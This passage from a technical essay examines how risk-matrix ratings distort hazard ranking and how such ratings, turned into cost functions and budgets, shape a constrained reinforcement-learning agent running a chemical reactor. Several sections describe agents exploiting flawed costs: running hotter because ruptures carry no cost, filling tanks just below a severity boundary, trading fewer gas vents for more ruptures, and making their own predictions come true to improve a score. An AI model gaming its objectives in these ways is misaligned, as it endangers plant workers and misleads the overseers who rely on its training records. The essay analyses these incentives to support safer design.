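| Well-control problem | $12.5M | 10% | $1.25M | 15 (second) | 8 (third) |
| Blowout | $50M | 5% | $2.5M | 12 (third) | 5 (first) |

Some algebra explains the change. On a six-level scale, the descending product is

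$$(7-s)(7-f) = 49 - 7(s+f) + sf$$

If two hazards have levels with the same sum, ascending scores rank the more balanced one first, while descending scores rank the more lopsided one first. Adding the levels gives the same order whether scores ascend or descend.

Moving the boundaries between levels also changes the order. Thomas and colleagues set the upper limit of each middle probability band at a fixed multiple of its lower limit, then varied the multiple for the same well. With ascending scores, the well-control problem ranked first at a multiple of 2.15, last at 2.2, and second at 2.25, where the blowout ranked last.

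Adding the scores would not have prevented this. At 2.15 all three outcomes would tie, and at 2.25 the blowout would share last place despite having twice the expected loss of either of the others. (The loss boundaries mattered less: with ascending scores, moving them left the order unchanged.)

Very wide levels alone can cause reversals. Krisper works through an example of Cox's, based on a US military standard, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both leaks are arguably "frequent", the top likelihood level, so only severity separates them, and the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

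Another of the paper's measures, the lie factor, comes from the statistician Edward Tufte's work on misleading graphs. It is the proportional change in the real quantity divided by the proportional change in the score, so it equals 1 when both change by the same proportion. In the drilling matrix, going from loss level 3 to level 4 raises the midpoint by 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, but raises the score by only 33%, which gives a lie factor of 11.4. According to the paper's text, none of the 30 papers included enough figures for the calculation, yet its table has results for nine, with averages as high as 745 for losses and 5,935 for probabilities.

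In the register, the lie factor for severity rises from 9 between levels 1 and 2 to 36 between levels 4 and 5. A high lie factor is a good reason not to use level numbers as costs, but it doesn't prove that the rating puts hazards in the wrong order, because it only measures the distances between them.

### A test on blood transfusions

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for reversals in real data. They listed 12 infections and contaminants that a blood transfusion can transmit, from HIV to the mostly harmless TT virus, with Canadian frequency estimates from 1987 to 1996. They scored the severity of each themselves, using powers of ten from 10 to 100,000. The correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition.

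Even so, the matrix gave no real infection a higher colour rating than a riskier one. Epstein-Barr virus rated medium, with a calculated risk of 90, and every infection that rated low had a risk of 3 or less. To produce a reversal, the researchers had to fit a curve to the data and generate four hypothetical hazards in a gap where no real infection fell. Two of the four rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus rated low with a risk of 10 on the fitted curve, or 3 from the observed data. The researchers concluded the theoretical problem was real but had limited practical scope.

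That seems a fair reading of 12 infections, but the matrix's logarithmic axes made the test easier than Cox's example. The reversal could also have been avoided by colouring each cell according to the sum of its severity and frequency levels. With the study's levels numbered from the bottom, TT virus has severity 1 and frequency 6, for a sum of 7, and the two hypothetical hazards each have a sum of 6, but the colouring rated TT virus below them.

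### How much better design can fix

The most effective repair is to use logarithmic axes and colour the matrix by the sum of the levels. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that logarithmic axes remove some of the limitations of linear ones. Lines of equal risk become straight diagonals. Cox's second lemma requires an axis that reaches zero, which a logarithmic axis never does, so the lemma no longer applies and a rare catastrophe no longer has to be green. The first lemma still holds, because neighbouring cells overlap in risk on any axes.

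In the register, a designer could colour sums up to 5 green, 6 and 7 yellow, and 8 or more red. Green cells then stop at $1,000 a year and red cells start at $10,000, so no green hazard can exceed a red one, and every rising line from green to red passes through yellow. The relief release is green and the other three hazards are yellow. The drawback is that yellow cells span $100 to $100,000 a year.

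In *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, Baybutt (2015) goes further by defining what the number in each cell means. In his example for the risk to an individual, it is how many factors of ten the safeguards must reduce the frequency by. A death in the highest frequency band, up to 0.5 a year, gets a 4, so the safeguards must make it 10,000 times rarer. Each number is the sum of the frequency and severity levels minus 5, and the risk is tolerable if the result is zero or less. The scheme treats a death as ten times as bad as a hospital stay and a thousand times as bad as a first-aid case, and a company would have to decide whether it agrees with those ratios.

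Primatech's *Designing Risk Matrices* gives rules for building such a matrix. If a company applies the same requirements to comparable risks, combinations of levels with equal risk should get the same rating, and different ratings should not share risk values. No grid of rectangular cells can fully satisfy the second rule, and Primatech says only that good design can minimise the problem. The company must also divide the risk it tolerates for the whole facility by the number of scenarios, because otherwise a hundred hazards that each just pass would together reach a hundred times that total.

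Baybutt (2016), in *Designing risk matrices to avoid risk ranking reversal errors*, counts reversals among the most significant flaws in risk matrices but holds that design can deal with them. He is largely right about matrices whose bands have stated quantities, because the only remaining errors are between neighbouring sums and their maximum size is known. His design rules can't help where severity 4 just means "major". Once every band has figures, an agent's designer can multiply them and doesn't need the rating, although the matrix may still be useful in the safety team's meetings.

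*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments, with 2,699 members of the British public, that tested whether people read matrices correctly. In the first, people compared flood risks using either a matrix or a short text. Those with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers out of 18 and those with text averaged 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

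The second experiment varied the labels on scales where each level was five times the one before. People who saw the labels 1 to 5 averaged 7.6, and people who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4. Adding cells that grow with the risk and printing the meaning of each level on the axes brought the average to about 11. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the research, reports that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used a matrix of this shape.

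These results are encouraging for communication, but they don't answer Cox's objection. The experiments measured whether people understood the positions of hazards in a matrix, and people can understand a rating perfectly even when it puts hazards in the wrong order. Multiplying the better labels does, however, give the right order, as it did with the register's tenfold labels.

The hardest objection to answer concerns the assessors rather than the grid. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied how people rate the hazards of public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and long reflection did little to reduce the differences. Ball and Watt attribute them to worldviews and beliefs that assessors seldom state.

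No choice of axes or colours can correct for that. Chemical engineers with shared data may do better, since six of the seven teams in the ammonia study agreed on which event was least likely. But a disagreement of just one level is enough to put two hazards in the wrong order.

### What a reversal does to a learner

A safety team works through hazards in ranked order. If the relief release is ranked above the rupture, the team may fix the wrong valve first, and someone will probably ask why a small release outranks a burst vessel. People who work with a risk matrix notice such odd results. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA* lists overly conservative ratings for severe but unlikely scenarios among the difficulties its authors had with company matrices, and warns that overly strict criteria can lead to demands for safeguards that may not be warranted.

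The ranking affects a learning agent only through decisions the designer makes before training, and the most damaging of these is leaving a hazard out. Suppose the company gives the designer only the hazards with a product of 6 or more. The designer then writes cost functions and budgets for the tank fire and the relief release, but not for the rupture. In the earlier example, running the reactor at 475 K instead of 460 K earned an extra $50,000 a year but added $156,800 to the expected cost of ruptures. With no cost function for ruptures, the agent will run the reactor at 475 K to earn the extra $50,000.

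The agent may also make ruptures more likely to meet its other limits. Suppose a change in operation would halve relief releases and double ruptures. At the register's frequencies, the change would save $50 a year in releases and add $1,000 a year in ruptures. If the budget for relief releases is tight, training will favour the change, because only releases produce a cost signal.

This is why an optimiser handles a wrong ranking worse than a person would. A person who has forgotten about ruptures will sometimes run the reactor safely by chance. Training compares many ways of running it and keeps the one with the most reward, so it tends to find any reward that can be gained by risking the hazard that has no cost. The trained policy then applies the error at every step, which is 525,600 times a year if it makes one decision a minute.

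Using the ratings as extra weights does less harm. If the designer multiplies each event's dollar cost by its rating, one rupture counts as 6.25 tank fires instead of 10. This underweights ruptures, but the agent still has a strong reason to avoid them.

Ratings can also determine how much practice the agent gets. Suppose the designer divides 1,000 simulated emergencies among the four hazards in proportion to a score:

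| Hazard | Emergencies by product of levels | Emergencies by expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gas vent | 208 | 323 |
| Small relief release | 250 | 32 |
| Tank overfill with fire | 333 | 323 |
| Vessel rupture | 208 | 323 |

The agent would practise relief releases eight times as often as their expected loss justifies, and would see about a third fewer of the pump failures that can burst the vessel. There is little reason to divide up training by a score that gives the smallest hazard more practice than the rupture, although expected loss may not be the ideal basis either, since some emergencies are harder to learn than others.

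The training records would not show this error. The reward rises, the costs for fires and releases stay within budget, and a rupture is so rare that the simulator will probably never produce one. A reviewer who looks only at the training curves will see a success. The designer can catch the error before training by sorting the register by expected loss and then by rating, and asking the safety team about every hazard whose position changes.

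## What coarse categories hide from the agent

Sorting the register by expected loss reveals hazards that are ranked in the wrong order, but it can't separate hazards that share both a severity level and a frequency level, because the register gives them identical figures. The tank fire has severity level 4 and frequency level 2. A fire that costs $1.1 million and happens 0.00011 times a year gets the same levels, with an expected loss of $121 a year. So does a fire that costs $9.9 million and happens 0.00099 times a year, with an expected loss of about $9,800 a year, or 81 times as much. Giving very different quantities the same level is called range compression. Julian Talbot, a defender of risk matrices, quotes Cox's estimate that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of random pairs of hazards.

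A cost per event depends only on the severity bands, and two losses with the same cost can differ in severity by a factor of ten. The frequency bands also matter if the designer uses a frequency level to set a budget or a precursor cost.

### Inside a level and at its edge

Suppose the company's severity table rates a tank fire by how much liquid burns. A fire of 50 to 500 cubic metres is level 4, and a larger one is level 5. Each cubic metre burned loses the company $20,000. The agent decides how much liquid to keep in the tank, and each cubic metre in stock is worth $3 a year to the plant. The cost function assigns every level 4 fire the geometric midpoint of the level, $3.2 million. Assume also that a dollar of expected harm counts as much as a dollar of output, and that fires happen as often as the register lists.

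Cutting the stock from 450 to 55 cubic metres would reduce the loss from $9 million to $1.1 million. This would lower the expected loss by about $2,500 a year and reduce output by about $1,200 a year, so the plant should do it. The agent has no reason to make the cut, because its expected cost is $1,000 a year at both volumes.

The agent instead fills the tank to just under 500 cubic metres. One more cubic metre would raise the real expected loss by about $6 a year but the agent's cost by $9,000 a year. The agent would sacrifice thousands of dollars of output to stay below the boundary, but nothing to move further away from it. If the company moved the boundary to 300 cubic metres, the best policy would be to fill the tank to just under that level, just as moving the boundaries in Thomas and colleagues' drilling example reordered the hazards.

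People also respond to category boundaries. According to Krisper, changing a borderline rating so that a car component drops from ASIL D to ASIL C can halve the development effort. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may choose estimates that make a risk look lower, so that managers scrutinise it less. A reviewer can ask an expert to defend a suspiciously convenient estimate, but an agent's decision to hold 499 cubic metres of stock could look like an ordinary operating choice.

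A budget also acts as a threshold, because λ rises only after a policy has exceeded it. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a penalty meant to give the agent a reason to stay within the budget before that happens. Such a penalty might keep the agent further below its budget, but a small fire would still count as much as a large one if the cost signal gives both the same value.

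### The open top level

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of Thomas and colleagues' paper, gives an example of a matrix that assigns every loss above $20 million a severity score of 6. A loss of $50 billion, on the scale of BP's from the Macondo blowout, would get the same score as one of just over $20 million. The top category in the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, also has no upper limit, so it includes both one death and a hundred deaths. A presentation from NDIA, a defence industry association, lists the criteria for that category as one or more of a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss above $10 million.

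Primatech points out that the cell with the highest severity and lowest frequency, which contains the vessel rupture, covers the largest part of the risk space. The levels are therefore least informative there.

For example, suppose the agent can save $2,000 a year in pumping by storing the site's solvent beside the reactor. A rupture would then ignite the solvent and cost $2 billion instead of $20 million. At the register's rupture frequency, the extra damage adds about $63,000 a year to the expected loss. If the agent is charged $32 million for every rupture, its expected charge doesn't change, so it moves the solvent to save the $2,000.

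The same gap can affect what the agent does during an accident. Once the vessel has burst and the agent has incurred the highest cost, the cost signal gives it no reason to close the valves that would keep the fire from spreading to neighbouring tanks.

### Yes-or-no costs

Many published tasks use the coarsest severity scale, which has two levels, safe and unsafe. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues use it for exceeding a speed limit as well as for leaving a permitted area or touching the ground with a restricted limb.

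A yes-or-no cost has advantages. As *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) notes, an episode's total cost is zero exactly when no violation occurred. Otherwise the total counts the violations, which gives the learner more information than one pass or fail for the whole episode. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) favours yes-or-no answers in applications where people define what is safe, because a person can often say whether an action is acceptable without being able to score it.

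The same paper acknowledges that a learner can't easily extrapolate from yes-or-no answers to states it has not observed. If a simulator reports "safe" at 460, 465 and 470 K, for example, the learner can't tell where the limit is. Three numerical readings of a risk that rises with temperature would at least show that the limit is getting closer, even if they were somewhat noisy.

*AutoCost* (2023) tried to give agents more warning by adding a cost to every step that brought them closer to the nearest hazard. With CPO, a standard constrained learning algorithm, the agent quickly reached zero violations but earned less reward. Other hand-made cost functions also failed to combine zero violations with satisfactory reward, and the paper notes that a cost function that suits one algorithm may harm another's performance. These results are evidence against penalising every step towards a hazard,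 even from far away, but weaker evidence against a cost that starts at the limit and grows with the violation.

The more serious objection to yes-or-no costs concerns the size of the violations that remain. Banks often limit their value at risk, which amounts to capping the probability α of losing more than some amount ℓ. A budget on a yes-or-no cost has the same form:

$$P(\text{loss} > \ell) \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{loss} > \ell\}\big] \le \alpha$$

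The symbol **1** stands for a cost of 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) derives the best strategy for an investor under this limit. The investor buys enough protection against moderately bad markets to lose exactly the permitted amount in them, but goes without protection in the worst markets, where it is most expensive.

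One of their examples permits a 1% chance of finishing with less than 90% of the starting wealth. By their formulas, an investor with no limit would fall below that floor about 28% of the time. The limit reduces this to 1%. But in those worst cases the investor finishes with about 40% of the starting wealth or less, compared with 45% or less without the limit, because paying for protection in moderately bad markets leaves less money for the worst ones.

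A reactor agent has a similar incentive. Suppose it incurs a cost of 1 for any batch that passes 480 K. Preventing a brief overshoot takes a small cut in feed, while preventing a deep one after a long pump stop takes a large cut. The agent does best by preventing brief overshoots and allowing deep ones within its cost budget.

The investor in Basak and Shapiro's model can insure against each possible state of the market separately, but an agent at a plant usually has cruder options, so the effect could be smaller there. The effect also depends on the model, as Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that allowing for sudden price jumps alleviates the problem. But there is similar evidence from engineering. *Chance-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2017) varied the permitted probability of violating a power grid's limits from 1% to 15%. Lower probabilities generally meant smaller violations, but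 not at every step, and the paper concludes that limiting the size directly is more effective. Basak and Shapiro similarly limited the expected size of the loss below the floor, and their investor then did better in the worst markets than one with no limit.

The choice between a yes-or-no cost and a graded one should therefore depend on whether the real loss jumps or grows gradually. The reaction starts to run away at 480 K, so a cost that jumps at that temperature reflects a real jump in danger. The loss from a tank fire, however, grows steadily with the volume burned, so a yes-or-no cost would hide most of what the agent can influence.

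### Nested severity classes

Weather services also have to turn severity and likelihood into a few levels. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) sets out a method for doing so at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, using the example of a warning for heavy rain in Sydney over 24 hours. Rain above 100 mm is "moderate or worse", above 150 mm "severe or worse", and above 200 mm "extreme". The classes are nested, so 210 mm of rain belongs to all three.

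The forecaster makes one probability judgement for each class, which selects one cell in each column of the matrix:

| Judgement | Moderate or worse | Severe or worse | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (70% or more) | Orange | Red | Red |
| Likely (40% to 70%) | Yellow | Orange | Red |
| Possible (10% to 40%) | Yellow | Yellow | Orange |
| Unlikely (under 10%) | None | None | None |

The service issues the highest warning among the three selected cells. The warning level never drops as severity or likelihood rises. The bottom row carries no warning because otherwise the service would be warning all the time.

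To show why nesting matters, Taggart and Wilke compare two forecasts on a matrix whose classes do not overlap. Forecast A gives a 9% chance each to moderate, severe and extreme rain. All three are under 10%, so it triggers no warning. Forecast B gives 11% to moderate rain and nothing to the other classes, and triggers a yellow warning. Yet the chance of at least moderate rain is 27% under A and only 11% under B.

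With nested classes, A's probabilities become 27%, 18% and 9%. The first two are each high enough for a yellow warning, so A and B now both get yellow. Nesting removes the reversal, but two very different forecasts still get the same warning, so some range compression remains. The boundary effect also remains, because one more percentage point on the probability of extreme rain would raise A to orange.

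(Taggart and Wilke contrast their method with the UK Met Office's matrix, whose classes appear to be separate. They add that the office's actual practice may be closer to nesting than its matrix suggests.)

The second half of the method scores forecasts after the event, using separate penalties for each threshold in the matrix. At a 20% threshold, the penalty is 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for reporting "at least 20%" and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for reporting less. Honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty for any belief and any threshold, and also minimizes any weighted sum of the expected penalties, provided no weight is negative.

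The thresholds depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In a hypothetical river town, residents judge that failing to warn of a levee breach is four times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The service separately weights its three warning decisions by importance, at 1, 3 and 10.

Taggart and Wilke tested the scoring on a million simulated days. A forecaster who reported honestly had an average penalty of 0.0658. Of two others with the same information, the one who warned too readily averaged 0.0689 and the one who warned too reluctantly averaged 0.0693. A forecaster who never warned averaged 0.4178.

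### A staircase cost

A designer can borrow the nested thresholds for a cost function. The cost starts at zero and rises by a fixed increment each time the loss from an event passes a worse threshold. If $\Delta_k$ is the increment at threshold $t_k$ and *L* is the loss, the expected cost of one event is

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = \sum_k \Delta_k \, P(L \ge t_k)$$

With an increment of 1 at each rainfall threshold, Forecast A has an expected cost of 0.27 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.54 and Forecast B has 0.11. Any positive increments would give A the higher expected cost, so the staircase also distinguishes these two forecasts, which received the same warning colour.

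However, nesting isn't the reason for this, because assigning costs of 1, 2 and 3 to separate moderate, severe and extreme classes gives the same totals. Forecast A's problem came from separately comparing each class's probability with a threshold. A designer would recreate that problem by giving each of these severity classes its own cost function and a budget of 10%. Policy A would then meet all three budgets, and policy B would exceed one. With nested classes and the same budgets, A would exceed two and B would still exceed one.

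Stepped costs are also useful while an accident is developing. If the agent incurs an additional cost each time the fire grows past a threshold, it still has a reason to stop the fire from getting worse. The designer has to add only the difference between the new level's cost and the previous level's. With the severity numbers 1 to 5, adding every level's full cost would give a rupture a cost of 15 instead of 5.

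A yes-or-no cost has one threshold, and adding thresholds brings it closer to a graded cost. *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (2009) gives the underlying identity, which is that the expected excess over a limit equals the probability of exceeding a threshold, integrated over all thresholds above that limit. In practice, a designer doesn't need many thresholds. If each is double the one before, 17 levels cover the range from $1,000 to $100 million, and charging the geometric midpoint of each level keeps the charge within a factor of 1.4 of the real loss. With tenfold levels, that factor is 3.2.

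Taggart and Wilke's results do not show that an agent trained on such a cost will be safe. Their weights of 1, 3 and 10 express how much each warning decision matters, so using them as increments would assign values to losses that nobody has estimated. Their proof also concerns forecasters, who can't change the weather. It could support training a separate model to predict how likely a loss is to pass each threshold. Using the same score as the agent's reward would be a mistake, because an agent that controls the plant could improve its score by making its own predictions come true.

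### Uncertainty about severity

A level also doesn't show how sure the safety team was. Krisper notes that a rating can't record an estimate that spans several levels, or one much narrower than a single level. Primatech warns that ignoring such uncertainty can lead a company to accept risks that exceed its own tolerance. The Ministry of Defence notes that one event can have many outcomes. A fire may harm nobody or kill several people, and the team has to choose which outcome to rate.

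Taggart and Wilke's case study of Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023, shows that a single forecast figure can hide the possibility of severe rain. A single run of one weather model predicted 57 mm of rain in a day for Cairns, far below the lowest warning threshold. A set of 51 runs from the same forecasting centre implied about a 15% chance of passing the extreme threshold of 415 mm, which was enough for an orange warning. Cairns received 370 mm, which counted as severe. The case covers one city on one day, so it can't show which forecast is better in general.

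For the vessel rupture, the designer can ask the safety team how likely the loss is to exceed each of several thresholds. The figures below are invented. The first increment is the midpoint of the lowest tenfold band, and each later increment is the difference between the midpoints of neighbouring bands.

| Threshold | Chance that a rupture passes it | Increment | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
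| $1M | 100% | $3.2M | $3.2M |
| $10M | 80% | $28.5M | $22.8M |
| $100M | 20% | $285M | $56.9M |
| $1B | 1% | $2.85B | $28.5M |

The most likely band is still $10 million to $100 million, so the team would give the rupture the same severity level, 5. But the average cost of a rupture is about $111 million, not $32 million, and ruptures costing more than $100 million account for about four-fifths of that average. A CMDP limits an expected total, so the charge should be the average. One rupture then counts as much as about 35,000 gas vents instead of 10,000, and the precursor cost for each demand on the trip rises from $320,000 to $1.1 million.

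This calculation is weakest in the last row. Few people can tell a 1% probability from a 2% one, but if the team had said 2% instead of 1%, the average would be $140 million. The table at least shows which judgement matters most, so the team can focus on it.

The designer can charge the agent the average loss for every rupture or have the simulator draw a loss at random. Random draws make training noisier, but they are necessary if the company wants to limit the worst outcomes as well as the average. Either way, the probabilities should depend on the state of the plant. With solvent beside the reactor, the chance of a loss above $1 billion would be much higher than 1%, and a fixed average would again give the agent no reason to keep the solvent away.

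If the team will give only an interval, such as $3 million to $300 million, the designer can check whether the uncertainty changes the decision. Running the reactor at 475 K instead of 460 K earns an extra $50,000 a year but causes 0.0049 more ruptures a year. If a dollar of harm counts as much as a dollar of output, the hotter setting pays only when a rupture costs less than about $10 million. The team then only needs to decide whether a rupture could plausibly cost less than $10 million, because the decision is the same at $30 million as at $300 million.

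## Adding up unlike hazards

A designer with a figure for every hazard still has to combine them, because a budget limits the total. The invented register's total of $3,100 a year adds across rows, across kinds of harm, and across possible outcomes. The kinds of harm differ because a gas vent wastes product, while a burst vessel can also kill people. The outcomes differ because each row's expected loss averages thousands of uneventful years with one disastrous one.

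### Splitting one hazard into many rows

Suppose a fire at the plant's truck loading bay would cost $3.2 million and happens 0.002 times a year. A more detailed study then finds 25 separate causes, such as a split hose or a loose coupling, each of which starts a fire 0.00008 times a year. The team replaces the single row with 25, although nothing at the bay has changed:

| | One row | 25 rows |
|---|---|---|
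| Frequency level | 3 | 1 each |
| Severity and frequency levels added | 7 (yellow) | 5 each (green) |
| Severity and frequency levels multiplied | 12 | 4 each |
| Yearly loss, from the actual frequencies | $6,300 | $6,300 in total |
| Yearly loss, from the midpoints of the bands | $10,000 | $2,500 in total |

The UK Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting" and says there is no single correct level of detail for defining a safety issue. The safety engineer Clemens (2000) warns that an analyst can use it deliberately to hide an unacceptable risk. In his example, a vehicle loses a front wheel at highway speed and crashes fatally. If the analyst lists the wheel's parts instead, one row might be a stripped thread on a mounting stud. That failure only shifts the load to the other studs, so its severity is lower too. No row then includes the fatal crash.

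A team can also split hazards into more rows innocently, just by being thorough. Clemens points out that a plant with many rows may therefore look more dangerous than one whose analyst did a superficial job. Neither the number of rows nor the colour of each row is a good guide to the total risk.

The French authorities tried to deal with this by counting accidents. INERIS's *Fiches pratiques* (2008), a guide from France's industrial risk institute, explains the rule for major hazard sites. If more than five accidents fall in the upper tolerable cells of the official risk matrix, the operator has to analyse them further. (At existing plants, only accidents placed there because of lethal effects count.) Suppose a plant has six accidents in the "catastrophic" severity class, each with a frequency of 0.00002 a year. All six are in those cells, so the rule applies. The operator can merge them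 without changing the total frequency. Merging them in pairs gives three accidents at 0.00004 a year, which are still in the same cells but too few for the rule to apply. Merging all six gives one accident at 0.00012 a year, which is in an unacceptable cell.

Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, reports that manufacturers propose grouping accidents together to comply with the rule, so equivalent plants may show different numbers of accidents. Splitting accidents makes it easier to meet a limit on each row, and merging them makes it easier to meet a limit on the number of rows, so neither limit can replace a limit on the total.

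Aviation regulators faced a similar problem as designers added more safety-critical systems to aircraft. According to *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982, mainly to keep the added systems from making a catastrophic accident more likely.

Splitting a hazard into several rows doesn't change the expected cost for an agent with a single summed cost, provided the simulator uses the actual frequencies. Each fire costs $3.2 million whichever hose or coupling caused it, so 25 rows add up to the same expected cost as one row covering all the causes. But if the designer gives each row its own budget, set at the top of frequency level 1, the agent can cause 25 × 0.0001 = 0.0025 fires a year and meet every limit, which is more than the 0.002 a year the plant started with. And if the company passes on only the hazards with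 a product of 6 or more, as in the earlier example, it leaves out all 25 rows and the agent has no cost for fires at the loading bay.

### Charging twice for one event

Overlapping rows cause the opposite error. Suppose one row covers ruptures after a loss of cooling and another covers ruptures after a runaway reaction. If a pump stops, and the loss of cooling leads to a runaway reaction that bursts the vessel, the rupture matches both rows. Code that adds the charges from both will charge $64 million for it instead of $32 million.

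Double charging distorts the agent's choices, even though it may seem to err on the safe side. A rupture caused by a blocked outlet might match only one row and cost $32 million. The agent would then accept almost two ruptures from blocked outlets to prevent one from lost cooling, although each rupture does the same damage.

Severities can overlap as well. If a rupture sets fire to a nearby tank, the agent's cost signal should add the tank's loss to the rupture's, unless the safety team's $32 million figure already includes the tank.

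Expected losses from separate hazards add correctly even when the hazards have a common cause, as long as each hazard's frequency takes that cause into account and no loss is counted under two hazards. Clemens says that the risks of separate hazards add up to roughly the risk of the whole system because the hazards are largely independent, but the sum doesn't require independence. A designer can avoid double counting by attaching the cost signal to the loss itself, such as "the vessel bursts", and using the causes only to build the simulator.

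### One budget for every kind of harm

When each loss is counted only once, a single sum helps the agent reduce risk efficiently. Clemens recommends spending money where it removes the most risk per dollar, which may not be on the largest hazard. An agent with one cost and one budget does the equivalent automatically, by reducing whichever harm it can reduce with the least loss of reward.

The same freedom lets the agent offset a higher risk of a rare disaster by reducing minor events. In the register, gas vents and vessel ruptures each have an expected loss of $1,000 a year. An agent that eliminates the vents can double the rupture frequency, from once in 32,000 years to once in 16,000, without changing its total cost. Using severity levels as costs would allow a far larger increase in ruptures, but even correct dollar values allow this trade. The people who work beside the reactor might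 not accept double the risk of dying in a rupture in exchange for less wasted gas.

If each kind of harm has its own cost function and budget, the agent can't offset more ruptures with fewer vents. Training then uses a separate λ for each limit, and the ratio between the λs implies an exchange rate between the harms. Suppose the cost functions count events, and training ends with λ at $500 per vent and $50 million per rupture. At the margin, the plant is giving up as much output to prevent one rupture as to prevent 100,000 vents, although the dollar losses from one rupture equal those from only 10,000 vents. Management may accept that ratio or decide that it set one of the limits badly.

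With separate budgets, however, λ for vents falls to zero once the agent is well within its vent limit. The agent then has no reason to prevent another vent, even if doing so would cost almost nothing. A designer can avoid this by keeping the separate limits and also subtracting a small dollar charge from the reward for every event.

### The quantitative risk norm

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, developed a scheme of separate limits for automated vehicles. They argue that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, doesn't suit a vehicle that makes its own decisions. That analysis treats exposure to each driving situation as given, but an automated vehicle's earlier decisions affect which situations it meets. For example, a fault that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared can be dangerous with a human driver, but an automated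 vehicle that detects the fault can slow down and leave more room. They also argue that the number of situations to analyse is practically infinite.

Warg and colleagues also object to how ISO 26262 handles split safety goals. Engineers can divide a goal rated ASIL A, the least strict level, among thousands of software elements that each inherit the same rating. The goal keeps its rating even though thousands of faults could now violate it. Warg and colleagues propose adding up frequencies instead.

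In their method, the company first defines several consequence classes and sets a maximum frequency for each. The paper's example has three classes for injuries, up to fatalities, and three for lesser harms, such as damaged bodywork or a frightened pedestrian.

Next, the company sorts everything that could go wrong into incident types. The types must be mutually exclusive, so that no incident belongs to two, and collectively exhaustive, so that every conceivable incident belongs to one. The paper gives three types involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users:

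- The vehicle passes within a metre of the person at more than 10 km/h without touching them. This contributes only to the lesser harms.
- The vehicle hits the person at under 10 km/h. In the paper's made-up figures, 70% of these collisions cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones.
- The vehicle hits the person at between 10 and 70 km/h, which can also be fatal.

The boundaries between types should follow differences in harm. Separating collisions at 17 km/h from those at 19 km/h would be too fine, but a boundary at 10 km/h makes sense if severe injuries become much more likely above it.

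The company then gives each incident type a maximum frequency, and each of these limits becomes a safety goal. The limits have to satisfy

$$\sum_k f_{j,k} < f_j^{\text{acceptable}} \quad \text{for every class } j$$

where $f_{j,k}$ is how often incidents of type *k* lead to a consequence in class *j*. If slow collisions happen ten times in some period, they add seven to the total for light injuries and three to the total for moderate ones. If either total is too high, the company has to lower the limit for at least one incident type that contributes to it.

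A designer can turn this into a CMDP with one cost function and one budget per class:

$$c_j = \sum_k P(\text{class } j \mid \text{incident } k)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{incident } k], \qquad J_{c_j}(\pi) \le d_j$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the incident happens and 0 otherwise. Each budget $d_j$ is the class's yearly limit, scaled to the length of an episode in the same way as a tolerable frequency. A slow collision adds 0.7 to the cost for light injuries and 0.3 to the cost for moderate ones.

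The table below applies this to the register. The percentages and limits are invented. Each event counts toward the class for the worst injury it causes.

| Event | Events per year | Minor injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas vent | 0.32 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Small relief release | 0.0032 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Tank overfill with fire | 0.00032 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Vessel rupture | 0.000032 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
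| **Expected per year** | | 0.0036 | 0.00010 | 0.000047 |
| **Limit per year** | | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |

The plant meets all three limits. If the agent eliminates vents and doubles ruptures, the dollar total stays at $3,100 a year, but fatal events rise to 0.000063 a year, which exceeds the limit.

Nobody had to decide how many minor injuries equal a death. Within the column for deaths there is still an exchange rate, because one rupture counts as much as five tank fires. But that ratio comes from estimates of how often each event kills someone, which evidence can improve. It isn't a judgement about what a life is worth. (A fire that kills one person and a rupture that kills ten would each count once, so the company might want another class for multiple deaths.)

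The scheme still needs limits, and Warg and colleagues deliberately don't propose any. They say that how safe an automated vehicle must be is still an open question, and partly a political one. They expect some people to object to stating how many deaths and injuries a company may cause per hour of operation. They respond with the good point that existing standards already implicitly allow some harm.

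The other requirement is the conditional probabilities, which should depend on the state of the plant, as the loss from a rupture does. For example, a tank fire is more likely to kill someone at shift change, when more people walk past.

Making the list of incident types exhaustive also achieves less for a learning agent than for a safety case. A designer can make any list exhaustive by adding a type called "other", but the simulator produces only the events that someone programmed into it, and nobody can estimate how often an unimagined event kills people.

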